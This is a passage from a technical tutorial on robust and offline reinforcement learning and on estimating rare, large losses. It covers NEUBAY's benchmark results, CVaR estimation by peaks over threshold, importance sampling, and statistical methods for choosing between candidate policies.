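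Long simulations normally fail because the model's errors accumulate. NEUBAY limits this in three main ways. It stops an episode when the networks' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It uses the standard technique of layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside each network and so limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. It also uses 100 networks instead of the usual handful, so that the ensemble represents the posterior better.

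In most tasks, a quarter of the simulated episodes lasted at least 64 steps, and in some tasks at least 512. When Ni and colleagues lowered the disagreement threshold for stopping episodes to a level that a tenth of the recorded steps exceed, the average score on the 12 D4RL movement datasets fell from 80 to 23. The agent's value estimates had become far higher than its real returns.

The stopping rule works only if disagreement identifies the bad predictions. On one cheetah dataset, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.80. Vakalis's tests suggest this won't hold everywhere.

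### Results on 33 datasets

NEUBAY had the highest average score of any method on 7 of the 33 datasets, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. It scored 106 on a dataset from a moderately good two-legged walker, where the previous best was 96. Its averages over whole groups of datasets are less favourable.

| Group | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL movement | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
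| NeoRL movement | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The compared methods in the last two rows are the best ones that learn a model. Ni and colleagues describe NEUBAY as competitive with the leading pessimistic methods, which is fair for the first group but too favorable for the mazes.

The quality and variety of the data explain part of the pattern. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with a moderate variety of actions, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with little variety. Ni and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may represent the posterior poorly when the data are so narrow. Lobo and colleagues' theorem about overestimation assumes a correct posterior, so it may not apply in these cases.

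Adding a penalty on disagreement to NEUBAY sometimes helped a great deal, raising the score from 54 to 106 on one hopper dataset and from 25 to 48 on another. But each dataset needed a different penalty, and in the mazes every penalty made things worse. Averaged over the 12 D4RL movement datasets, a small penalty made almost no difference, while the largest reduced the score from 80 to 57. These results are evidence against heavy pessimism as a default, but they don't show that a light penalty does harm.

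The results also don't show that learning at run time produced most of NEUBAY's success. Ni and colleagues trained a version without memory, which can't use its history to work out which model is true. It scored 76 on the D4RL movement datasets, compared with 80 for the full version, and did slightly better than the full version on the NeoRL movement datasets. Memory was essential in the mazes, where removing it cut the average score over four tasks from 43 to 1. On the movement tasks, NEUBAY's success seems to come more from long simulations than from exploring at run time.

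Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by testing policies in the true environment, as most of their competitors do. A hospital with only records can't do this. When Rigter and colleagues chose RAMBO's settings without such tests, its average score fell from 69 to 65.

### When is exploring affordable?

Trying the unknown arm for ten pulls costs three wins at worst if its payout rate is 20%. Trying an unknown drug dose may cost a life. The value of exploring depends on this difference, which the machine example can make precise. With a repair cost of c, running hard until the first breakdown has an average value of

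84.1 − 0.442c

This beats running gently if a repair costs less than about 54.5. If the operator can't repair the machine at all, a breakdown loses the 54 that gentle running would have earned from the next day onwards, and the advantage of exploring shrinks to 0.2. Remembering the breakdown is then useless, because no decisions remain. If the breakdown also injures someone, running gently is clearly better.

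A Bayesian can again answer that if the reward reflects how bad the injury is, the best Bayes-adaptive policy won't take the risk, but this works only if the models include the injury. Records of a gently run machine may contain no breakdowns, let alone injuries, so networks fitted to them have no basis for predicting either.

Such mistakes are hard to detect from benchmark scores. A simulated robot that falls over gets a low score for that episode and starts again. On the D4RL movement tasks, Ni and colleagues averaged scores over 120 episodes, 20 from each of six training runs. A policy that fails disastrously once in 1,000 episodes would get through a test of that size without a disaster 89% of the time, and a single disaster among the 120 episodes would barely change the average. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

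Pessimism can also do harm. If a hospital's usual treatment is poor, a policy that stays close to the records will keep recommending it over better ones. More data is still needed with either approach, and a small trial, like the pilot of ten robots, can limit the harm done in collecting it. A factory with 100 machines could run one of them hard for ten days. That machine would have an 82% chance of surviving if the daily breakdown rate is 2%, and an 11% chance if it is 20%.

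## Estimating rare and very large losses

A short test can easily miss a rare disaster, so an operator needs to know how much a clean record proves. If disasters vary in size, the operator also has to judge how far the next one could exceed the largest on record.

### What a clean record proves

The earlier calculation for sampled environments also works for episodes. If each episode fails independently with probability p, setting the chance of n clean episodes, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

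p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 episodes without a failure, the operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes three million episodes without a failure. Both figures come from what statisticians call the rule of three, which *Very Fast Streaming Submodular Function Maximization* (2020) uses to judge how likely a stream of data is to produce anything new.

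Engineers call tests based on this calculation zero-failure tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that the simple version assumes the same chance of failure in every run, and also considers developers who have already tuned their system to pass. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies for 1,000 episodes each, and every policy has a 0.3% chance of failing in any episode. Each policy has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one does so is 64%. The bound means very little if the engineer reports it for that policy alone.

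Measuring a failure rate takes far more episodes than bounding it. The relative error of an estimate from n episodes is

√( (1 − p) / (pn) )

which is the square root of the relative variance in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026). An error of 10% therefore requires about 100/p episodes, a figure that *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) also gives. That is 100,000 episodes for a failure rate of one in 1,000, and 100 million for one in a million.

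Tail averages have the same problem. With 1,000 episodes and a tail fraction of 0.001, the estimated CVaR is the worst loss in the batch. In *Optimizing Tail Risks Using an Importance Sampling Based Extrapolation for Heavy-Tailed Objectives*, Deo and Murthy (2020) say that estimating a 1% tail average takes at least 100 times as many samples as estimating the mean. By the same rule, a 0.1% tail average takes at least 1,000 times as many.

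### When a few losses dominate the average

Even the ordinary average can be unreliable if the tail is fat. In the simplest example, the Pareto distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

x^(−1/ξ), for x of at least 1

The shape ξ measures how fat the tail is. The mean loss is 1/(1 − ξ), and the worst share α of episodes contributes a fraction α^(1−ξ) of it. The worst 0.1% of episodes contribute about 3% of the mean when ξ = 0.5 and half of it when ξ = 0.9. At ξ = 0.9, the worst one in a million episodes still contribute a quarter of the mean.

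An engineer who runs 1,000 episodes at ξ = 0.9 has a 37% chance of seeing none of the worst 0.1% of losses. Batches that miss these losses average about 5, although the true mean is 10, and the engineer can't detect the shortfall from the batch alone.

Estimates of the tail average are unreliable even when the tail is less heavy. At ξ = 0.5, the CVaR for the worst 0.1% is 63, but the largest loss in a batch of 1,000 episodes has a median of 38 and is below 63 in 78% of batches. An engineer who uses that loss to estimate the CVaR will usually get a figure that is too low, and occasionally one that is far too high.

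The usual margin of error assumes a finite variance, so it doesn't apply once ξ reaches 0.5 and the variance is infinite. Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, use averages that are less affected by extreme values. One version divides the data into groups and takes the median of the group averages. These methods still assume a finite variance, and for a tail fraction of 0.001, Holland and Haress's guarantee at 95% confidence requires at least 43,000 episodes. Limiting the influence of a single extreme loss is also risky in a safety test, where that loss may be the only evidence of the danger.

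### Extrapolating from moderately large losses

Extreme value theory offers a way to use more of the data. For nearly all common distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold follow approximately the same formula, whatever the distribution looks like below the threshold. This formula is the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability that an excess is larger than y is

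(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is again the shape of the tail, and σ sets the scale of the excesses. The peaks-over-threshold method uses this result in four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, such as the loss that 5% of episodes exceed.
2. Subtract u from every loss above it to get the excesses.
3. Find the values of ξ and σ that fit the excesses best.
4. Use the fitted distribution to calculate the CVaR.

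Let s be the share of losses above u divided by the tail fraction. The loss that marks the start of the tail, which is the percentile criterion's score with its sign reversed, is

q = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1)

Adding the average amount by which losses in the tail exceed q gives

CVaR = u + σ/(1 − ξ) × [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

Suppose 5% of losses exceed u = 100, σ is 50 and the tail fraction is 0.001. Then s = 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the results are:

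| Shape ξ | Loss exceeded in 0.1% of episodes | Average loss in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 340 | 420 |
| 0.5 | 710 | 1,410 |
| 0.9 | 1,920 | 18,800 |

From ξ = 1 the mean is infinite, and so is the CVaR.

The answer depends heavily on ξ, which is hard to estimate. With k excesses, its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k. If the engineer has 1,000 episodes, 50 of them exceed the threshold. An estimate of ξ = 0.5 then has a standard error of 0.21, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.92 and covers every row of the table. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 requires 900 excesses, or 18,000 episodes.

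Lowering the threshold gives the engineer more excesses, but the formula may fit them badly. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) therefore automate the choice of threshold in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*. Their program fits the distribution above a series of candidate thresholds, tests each fit and applies a stopping rule to the results. A fitted formula that passes the test may still be wrong, especially beyond the largest recorded loss.

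### Testing the extrapolation

In a later paper, *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021), Troop, Godin and Yu correct two sources of error. The true tail differs from the fitted formula at any finite threshold, and this difference also distorts the estimates of ξ and σ. Their method estimates how quickly the tail approaches the formula as the threshold rises, then subtracts the resulting errors.

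They tested it on 15 fat-tailed distributions with known CVaRs, using a tail fraction of 0.002. Samples ranged from 5,000 to 50,000 losses, so the plain tail average used between 10 and 100 of them. The corrected method had the smallest typical error in all but a few cases, all with samples of 5,000. The plain average was less biased on some distributions, but it varied so much from sample to sample that it was usually further from the true CVaR.

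Troop and colleagues also give a confidence interval, which should contain the true CVaR 95% of the time. With 50,000 losses, it came close to that rate for most distributions, but for one it contained the true value only 73% of the time. That distribution approaches the fitted formula very slowly, so the program set a high threshold, which left few excesses to fit. An engineer with real data doesn't know which kind of distribution produced it, and so can't tell whether the interval's actual success rate is close to 95% or much lower.

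### Training a policy on the fitted tail

The fitted tail can also guide training. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) changes each parameter of a policy slightly, re-estimates the CVaR by peaks over threshold, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The ordinary method follows the same steps but estimates the CVaR with the plain tail average.

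Their first test had one policy parameter and losses drawn directly from a generalised Pareto distribution. Each update used 2,000 losses and a tail fraction of 0.002, so the plain average used four losses. Over 50 runs, fitting the tail found the best parameter faster than the plain average did, and its advantage grew as ξ rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Davar and colleagues point out that these conditions were ideal, because the fitted formula exactly matched the distribution of the losses.

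The second test was financial hedging. A bank has sold an option and must pay the customer if a share price ends above an agreed level, so it trades each week to offset the possible payment. The policy sets how much of one type of risk to remove. A search with a million simulated price paths for each setting put the best value at about 0.60, with a CVaR of 40.4 for the worst 0.1%. Davar and colleagues then trained with only 1,000 or 10,000 paths per estimate, so the plain tail average used just one or ten losses. The fitted tail gave clearly smaller errors over 100 runs, particularly with 1,000 paths. But neither method converged to the true best value, because both are biased when the sample is small.

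Changing one parameter at a time is impractical for a neural network. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) instead use software to differentiate the whole CVaR estimate, so a single calculation gives the gradient for all of their network's nearly 10,000 parameters. They trained the network to hedge an option on a share that occasionally jumps in price, again with a tail fraction of 0.001, and compared it with an identical network trained on the plain tail average.

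The two networks performed almost identically on 100,000 ordinary price paths. Pérez Mendoza and Godin then collected 3,000 paths with option payouts in the top 0.1%.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, plain average | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, plain average | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
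| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The fitted tail cut the mean loss on the extreme paths by 43%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that this doesn't mean overall risk fell by the same percentage. The extreme paths are those with the largest payouts, which need not be the ones on which each policy loses most. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the fitted tail lowered the CVaR faster at first, but the two methods were level after about 20 of the 50 training rounds.

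The table's results for ordinary and extreme paths are also hard to reconcile. About 100 of the 100,000 ordinary paths should have been extreme, and the network trained on the plain average should have lost more than 49.22 on about five of those. Its largest loss on the ordinary paths was 50.09, yet it lost as much as 114 on the extreme paths. If both samples came from the same market, a maximum that low would occur only about 1% of the time. The advantage appeared at all four training sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths, so it may well be real, but its size needs an independent check.

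The fitting method limits how fat the tail can be. Both hedging studies estimate ξ from the average excess Ȳ and the variance of the excesses S²:

ξ = ½ (1 − Ȳ²/S²)

This estimate of ξ can never exceed 0.5. Suppose the true ξ is 0.9 and the true CVaR is 18,800, as in the earlier table. Even if the engineer measures the average excess exactly, limiting ξ to 0.5 lowers the CVaR estimate to about 6,700. Davar and colleagues chose this estimator for hedging because it was more stable than the alternative they tried, but the extra stability comes from ruling out the fattest tails.

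### Making rare failures happen more often

An engineer with a simulator can use importance sampling, which makes rare failures common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for their increased frequency. Suppose the side wind on a drone is normally distributed with mean zero, and the drone crashes whenever the wind from the left exceeds four standard deviations. This happens on one flight in 32,000, and measuring the rate to within 10% without importance sampling takes about 3.2 million simulated flights.

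The engineer can instead simulate flights in which the average wind is already four standard deviations from the left, so that half of them crash. Each crash then counts with a weight

w(x) = f(x) / g(x)

where f is the real probability density of the wind x and g is the density in the simulation. A crash at exactly four standard deviations has a weight of about 1/3,000. Adding up the weights and dividing by the number of flights gives the real crash rate, and about 450 flights are enough for the same 10% accuracy.

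The correction works only if the simulation covers every way of failing. Suppose the drone also crashes in equally strong wind from the right. The true crash rate is now one in 16,000, but the simulation will practically never produce such a wind, so the engineer still gets one in 32,000 with an apparent accuracy of 10%. If the simulation did produce one of these crashes, its weight would be at least 26 billion and would ruin the estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem for rare outputs of language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the simulation produces more failures than before.

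Simulating a tenth of the flights in ordinary wind would keep every weight below 10. But crashes in wind from the right would still appear in only one flight out of 320,000, so the engineer would probably miss them. Simulating strong wind from both sides would be better, but the engineer would have to know that both are dangerous. Davar and colleagues raise the same difficulty for large financial portfolios, where nobody may know which combination of price changes causes the largest loss.

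Several methods look for the dangerous conditions automatically:

- The cross-entropy method starts with mild failures, adjusts the simulation to produce more of them, and repeats this with increasingly severe ones. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that the estimate becomes less stable when there are several separate ways to fail.
- Sequential Monte Carlo divides a rare failure into less rare stages. If a robot must lean, stumble and fall, and each stage follows the last 1% of the time, the engineer can copy the episodes that reach one stage and continue from there. The engineer then estimates three probabilities of 1% instead of one of a millionth.
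- When each simulation is expensive, a cheap approximation of the simulator can show where to run the real one, as in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026).
- For fat-tailed inputs, Deo and Murthy multiply the inputs from ordinary samples. Moderately large losses then tend to come from the same combinations of inputs as very large ones, so the enlarged cases resemble the rare ones. Starting from the worst 3% to estimate the worst 0.1% cuts the variance by a factor of very roughly 30.

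All of these methods estimate the failure rate in the simulator, which can be far from the real failure rate. If the wind's true standard deviation is 10% larger than the engineer assumed, a crash from the left happens once in about 7,200 flights instead of once in 32,000. Better sampling cannot correct this error, so the engineer should repeat the calculation for each plausible model.

### Searching for a failure

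Sometimes the engineer only wants to find individual failures, without estimating how common they are. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) calls this falsification. An adversary like the one in RARL does this during training, and a search program can look for failures in the finished policy.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a search for rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to choose disturbances that lead to a failure, while diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative network to produce such disturbances. Earlier tests of these methods had used simpler academic driving programs, so it was unclear whether they would work on a stronger one. Both found rare failures in simulation, where ordinary random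 testing had found none. The paper then looks for patterns of sensor noise that many of the failures share, which are more useful to an engineer than a list of separate crashes.

Finding a crash shows that it is possible in the simulator, but not how likely it is. Suppose a search finds that the truck crashes if 50 sensor readings in a row are slightly too high. If each reading is equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the chance of this is about 10⁻¹⁵. But if dirt on a lens affects every reading, the crash could happen on any muddy day. The engineer has to judge whether the errors are independent or share a cause before deciding whether the crash matters.

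A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence that failures are rare than a set of random tests that finds none. The 3/n bound applies to the random tests because they are independent draws from known conditions. A search program may have missed the conditions that cause failures, and running it for longer gives no comparable bound.

### Failures with a different cause

Peaks over threshold assumes that very large losses follow the same pattern as moderately large ones. Suppose the factory's recorded losses come from worn parts, and the fitted tail has a shape of 0.1, with the same threshold and scale as before. The estimated CVaR for the worst 0.1% is then 420. The factory also has a fire once in 50,000 episodes, which causes a loss of a million.

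There is an 82% chance that 10,000 recorded episodes contain no fire. But fires make up 2% of the worst 0.1% of episodes, so they add about 20,000 to the true CVaR. Without any fires in the data, the fit may look excellent and still miss this amount. Changing the threshold won't help, because losses from worn bearings carry no information about fires.

The bound for a clean record still holds if the 10,000 episodes come from the real factory. Under that bound, fires happen in fewer than 0.03% of episodes, but the average loss from fires could still be as high as 300 per episode. To narrow this estimate, the engineer needs other information, such as insurance records from similar factories or reports of small fires that workers put out. More simulation helps only if the simulator includes fires.

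This calculation also requires knowing that a fire costs a million. If the engineer can't name the largest possible loss, the bound on the failure rate doesn't limit the average loss.

### When the average loss has no limit

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how ordinary uncertainty about a model can produce a fat tail. If a quantity follows a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation, the chance of a value more than five standard deviations above the mean is about one in 3.5 million. If someone knows the mean but has to estimate the standard deviation from ten measurements, starting with no view about its size, Bayesian updating raises that chance to about one in 3,700. More measurements make the tail thinner, but it never falls off as fast as a normal distribution's tail.

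This matters most when harm grows exponentially with the quantity. If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of eˣ is 1.65. If the standard deviation has to be estimated, the average is infinite, whether the estimate uses ten measurements or a million. In Weitzman's model, prior knowledge cannot place a tight enough limit on the total damage from climate change, so a small chance of catastrophe can easily outweigh the effect of discounting future harm. The extreme version, in which the expected loss has no limit, is called the dismal theorem.

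The economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, although he agreed that the choice of distribution matters. A fat tail makes the expected loss infinite only if harm also grows without limit, and fast enough to outpace the falling probabilities. In the theorem, harm grows this way because each further loss of consumption hurts more as people approach having nothing, with no ceiling on the harm. If harm has a ceiling, the expected loss is finite, however fat the tail.

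Nordhaus's objection is a convincing reason not to treat the infinity as a literal guide to action, since an infinite average can't rank the policies. But adding a ceiling doesn't answer Weitzman's concern, because the result may then depend mostly on where the ceiling is. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he cared far more about the basic ideas than about their technical form. *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey by Conte and Kelly (2021), extends the discussion to natural disasters and infectious disease.

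The effect of a cap is easy to calculate for the generalised Pareto distribution. The table gives the average excess over the threshold, with σ = 50, when the engineer counts any excess above the cap as equal to the cap.

| Cap on the excess | ξ = 0.5 | ξ = 1 | ξ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thousand | 99 | 265 | 570 |
| One million | 100 | 495 | 3,010 |
| One billion | 100 | 841 | 30,970 |

The cap hardly affects the average loss when ξ = 0.5, but when ξ = 1.5, raising it from a million to a billion makes the average ten times as large. The estimate then depends largely on the cap, even if an engineer chose it only because it was a convenient round number.

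A cap on losses is easy to defend when the loss itself is limited. For example, a machine that breaks beyond repair costs its owner no more than the machine's remaining earnings. Capping losses at a company's own value is harder to defend as a measure of harm, because a fire that destroys the factory then scores the same as one that destroys the whole street. Training on that score does not reward a policy for preventing the larger fire once the smaller one is certain.

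An engineer can also cap the CVaR estimate without noticing. Davar and colleagues' program rejects any threshold at which the estimated ξ is above 0.9, to keep the estimate from becoming extremely large. In the earlier example, with σ = 50, this limits the CVaR to 18,800, whereas a cutoff of 0.99 would allow about 243,000. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the program uses the plain tail average instead, which may be based on a single loss.

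Percentiles stay finite even when the mean is infinite. With ξ = 1.5 and the same threshold and scale, one episode in 1,000 has a loss above about 11,900. The operator can still set a limit on how often losses exceed a stated amount, although such a limit does not account for how far they exceed it.

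## Comparing policies and deciding which to use

By this stage the engineer usually has several candidate policies, trained with different values of ε, penalties or random seeds. Careless testing can lead the engineer to choose the wrong one, and it may be unclear which is best even after careful testing.

### Setting up the test

Before training, the engineer should divide the plausible models into three groups: one for training, one for choosing between policies, and one that stays unused until the choice is final. Dividing them at random tests how well a policy performs on new models from the same source. The engineer can also test the policy on less familiar conditions by keeping a whole region out of training, such as every friction value below 0.3.

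Policies should face the same models, starting states and random disturbances, so that differences between models largely cancel out. Suppose two policies' returns each vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 and have a correlation of 0.9. The difference between their returns in a shared model has a standard deviation of about 9, compared with 28 if each policy gets its own models. Eighty shared models therefore give as precise a comparison as 800 separate models for each policy.

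Running more episodes can't make up for testing on too few models. Running 100 episodes in each of ten models gives 1,000 episodes, but only ten draws of the model.

An engineer who plans to train again later, for example on each new robot, is choosing a training method rather than a single policy. Comparing methods requires several training runs with each, because the same method can produce a good policy with one random seed and a bad one with another.

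### Measures and margins of error

For each policy, the engineer should report the mean, a few low percentiles, the CVaR and the return in the worst model, each with a confidence interval. The bootstrap is a common way to calculate these intervals. It draws models at random from those tested, allowing repeats, and recalculates the measure. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two policies, the engineer should calculate an interval for the difference between them, because the difference can be clear even when their separate intervals overlap.

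Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, show how unreliable comparisons can be without such intervals. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari video games, then checked what researchers would have concluded from fewer runs. Most published results on this benchmark used three or five runs, and with so few, the median score varied enough that the published order of two of the algorithms may be wrong. Reliable medians needed 50 to 100 runs.

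"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, because it needs fewer runs than the median. It is a poor choice for safety. If the 20 lowest-scoring of 100 training runs produce a robot that falls over, the interquartile mean leaves out all 20.

The bootstrap has a similar weakness, since it can't produce a loss larger than the largest one in the test. If a policy never failed, its bootstrap interval for the failure rate runs from zero to zero, so the engineer should use the 3/n bound instead.

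The measured score in the worst model tends to be too low, because the lowest of many noisy averages is partly due to bad luck. If 1,000 models are equally hard and each average has a standard error of 10, the lowest average will be about 32 points below the true score. Running fresh episodes in the worst few models corrects this.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The same effect inflates the highest score when several policies are compared. Suppose 20 policies are equally good, their returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20, and the engineer tests each for 400 episodes. On average, the highest estimated mean will be about 1.9 points too high. If the engineer chooses by CVaR with α = 0.05, the chosen policy's estimated CVaR will be about 4.6 points too high on average, because each estimate depends on only the worst 20 episodes. With fat-tailed losses, the error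 can be much larger.

Agarwal and colleagues found this problem in published results. Some researchers reported the highest test score from any point in training, or from any of several runs, while others reported the score at the end of training. This was partly why the algorithm CURL appeared to beat another, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it did far better than CURL's published results.

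The remedy is to test the winning policy once on the unused models and report that score. If the score is disappointing and the engineer switches to the runner-up, those models have influenced the selection, so the runner-up needs to be tested on new ones. New models are easy to generate with a simulator, but real test data may be hard to replace.

### Narrowing the list

The engineer can discard any policy that another policy matches or beats in every model. In the ten-model example, a policy that earned 70 in the first eight models, 55 in the ninth and 10 in the tenth would do worse than B in all of them. B would therefore have the higher mean, percentile, CVaR and worst case. Discarding this policy wouldn't change the regret of any other, because it is not the best policy in any model.

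The engineer can also compare the policies' full return distributions by plotting, for each return, the share of episodes that exceed it. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes how these plots can show stochastic dominance, where one curve lies above the other throughout. If a policy has the higher curve, its mean, percentiles and CVaR are all at least as good as the other policy's. When the curves nearly touch, the apparent dominance may be noise, so the engineer should keep both policies.

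*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) tests five methods on simulated robots, using a grid of models that vary three physical parameters. It scales the results so that 0 is the score of TD3, a standard algorithm trained in one simulator, and 1 is the score of M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the worst parameters. A third method, NR-MDP, uses an adversary that interferes with the robot's actions.

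| Method | Average over models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Domain randomisation has better average and worst-case results than TD3, RARL and NR-MDP, which leaves a choice between domain randomisation and M2TD3. Domain randomisation has the better average. M2TD3 has the better worst-case result, but this advantage is uncertain because the reported spread is about 1 for both methods.

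The next step is to plot each remaining policy's mean against its CVaR or worst case, which can reveal choices that a mixed objective would miss. Suppose three policies have means of 100, 78 and 60, and CVaRs of 0, 25 and 60 respectively. The middle policy doesn't maximize the mixed objective for any weight λ, but it is the best choice for an operator who wants the highest mean with a CVaR of at least 20.

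Finally, the engineer should vary λ, α and the weights on the models over ranges that seem reasonable. If the same policy scores best throughout, the exact values don't affect the choice. If the best policy changes, the engineer knows which value to examine more closely. The RRLS scores can't be used this way, because Zouitine and colleagues scale the two columns separately. An engineer would need the original returns to work out how much average performance M2TD3 loses for each point it gains in the worst model.

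### Estimating risk from recorded data

Sometimes the engineer can't try the new policy before deciding and has only records of an older one. The weights used in importance sampling can make these records represent the new policy. If the old policy μ chose action a in state s with probability μ(a | s), each recorded episode gets the weight

w = product over its steps of π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

As in the drone example, the engineer adds up the weights of the episodes with a return below some level and divides by the number of episodes. The result estimates how often the new policy π would get a return below that level. Repeating this for every level gives an estimate of the whole distribution of returns, from which the engineer can calculate percentiles and CVaR.

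Suppose a factory has records of 1,000 jobs. The old policy ran 20% of them at high speed, chosen at random, and the new policy would run 60%. Each fast job therefore has a weight of 3 and each slow job a weight of 0.5. Four of the 200 fast jobs lost 1,000 each, four of the 800 slow jobs lost 100 each, and the rest lost nothing. The old policy had a failure rate of 0.8%, and the estimate for the new one is

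(4 × 3 + 4 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 1.4%

The average loss in the worst 1% of jobs rises from 440 to 1,000.

The unequal weights make the estimate less precise. Here, 1,000 weighted records give about as much precision as 500 ordinary ones, so the estimate for the worst 1% rests on the equivalent of about five jobs. Each further decision of the same kind halves the equivalent number of records again, so with ten decisions in an episode, 1,000 records are equivalent to about one.

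The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the old choices and the results. If workers ran a machine fast only when it sounded healthy, and nobody recorded the sound, fast running will look safer than it is. Weighting also cannot correct for actions that the old policy never took, because the records contain no results from them.

For long episodes, the engineer can instead fit several models to the records and calculate the new policy's CVaR in each. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for self-driving cars at junctions without traffic lights. Each network in an ensemble predicts the full distribution of returns for an action, which gives a separate CVaR for each network. The standard deviation of these CVaRs measures epistemic uncertainty about the tail, and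 the average variance within the networks' predicted tails measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Their policy then maximises the average of the CVaRs, which is less cautious than pooling the predictions as 1R2R does. In the earlier example where half the networks predict 0 and the rest 100, the average CVaR is 50, while pooling gives 0. An engineer comparing policies should therefore report the lowest CVaR in the ensemble as well as the average.

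### A choice between two policies

Suppose an engineer tests two policies for 1,000 episodes each. Policy P fails twice and averages 100 in the other 998 episodes. Policy Q never fails and averages 96. If a failed episode returns x, P's overall mean is 99.8 + 0.002x, which equals Q's 96 when x is −1,900. Taking these results at face value, the engineer should choose P if failed episodes return more than −1,900 and Q if they return less.

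The test is weak evidence of which policy fails more often, though. If the policies were equally likely to fail, both failures would still come from the same policy about half the time. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.5. Testing both policies on the same 1,000 models doesn't help, because there are still only two failures to compare.

The 95% interval for P's failure rate runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. If Q never fails, the failed return at which the two policies tie could therefore be anywhere from about −450 to about −16,400. No failures were observed for Q, but that is also consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. If Q fails as often as P, P is better by about 4 points no matter how bad a failure is.

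A p-value of 0.5 doesn't show that the policies are equally safe. An engineer who starts with a uniform prior on each failure rate would put the chance that P fails more often at 88%, and the policies' average returns would still be equal if a failed episode returned about −1,900. Earlier evidence can change this break-even return a great deal. If similar policies had failed once in 10,000 episodes, and the engineer gave that record full weight for both P and Q, the break-even return would drop to about −21,900.

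The choice also depends on the criterion. The table assumes that a failed episode returns −500 and that every other episode returns exactly its policy's average.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 96 |
| 1st percentile | 100 | 96 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 76 | 96 |
| Worst episode | −500 | 96 |

P ranks above Q on the 1st percentile however bad the failures are, because failures make up only 0.2% of episodes. Q ranks higher on a mixture of the mean and the CVaR once the weight on the CVaR exceeds about 0.12.

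Sometimes the engineer can choose without more tests, based on how bad a failure would be. If a failure only wastes a day's work and returns −100, P is better even if its failure rate is 0.72% and Q's is zero. If a failure could injure someone and the engineer scores it at −100,000, Q is better on the present evidence, even with the earlier 10,000 episodes included. Choosing Q gives up only about 4% of the return.

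Between these extremes, more testing is worthwhile. If Q has no failures, P must have at least six for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. If P's true failure rate is 0.2% and Q never fails, testing each for about 4,000 episodes gives an 80% chance of such a result. The engineer should fix the number of episodes in advance, since stopping once the result looks significant makes a false positive more likely.

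A less demanding step is to run both policies many times in the two models where P failed. If P fails there repeatedly and Q doesn't, the engineer has found a specific weakness in P and may be able to correct it. These extra episodes should not count towards the overall failure rate, since the engineer chose the two models because P had failed in them.

### RobustRLlib's comparison of existing methods

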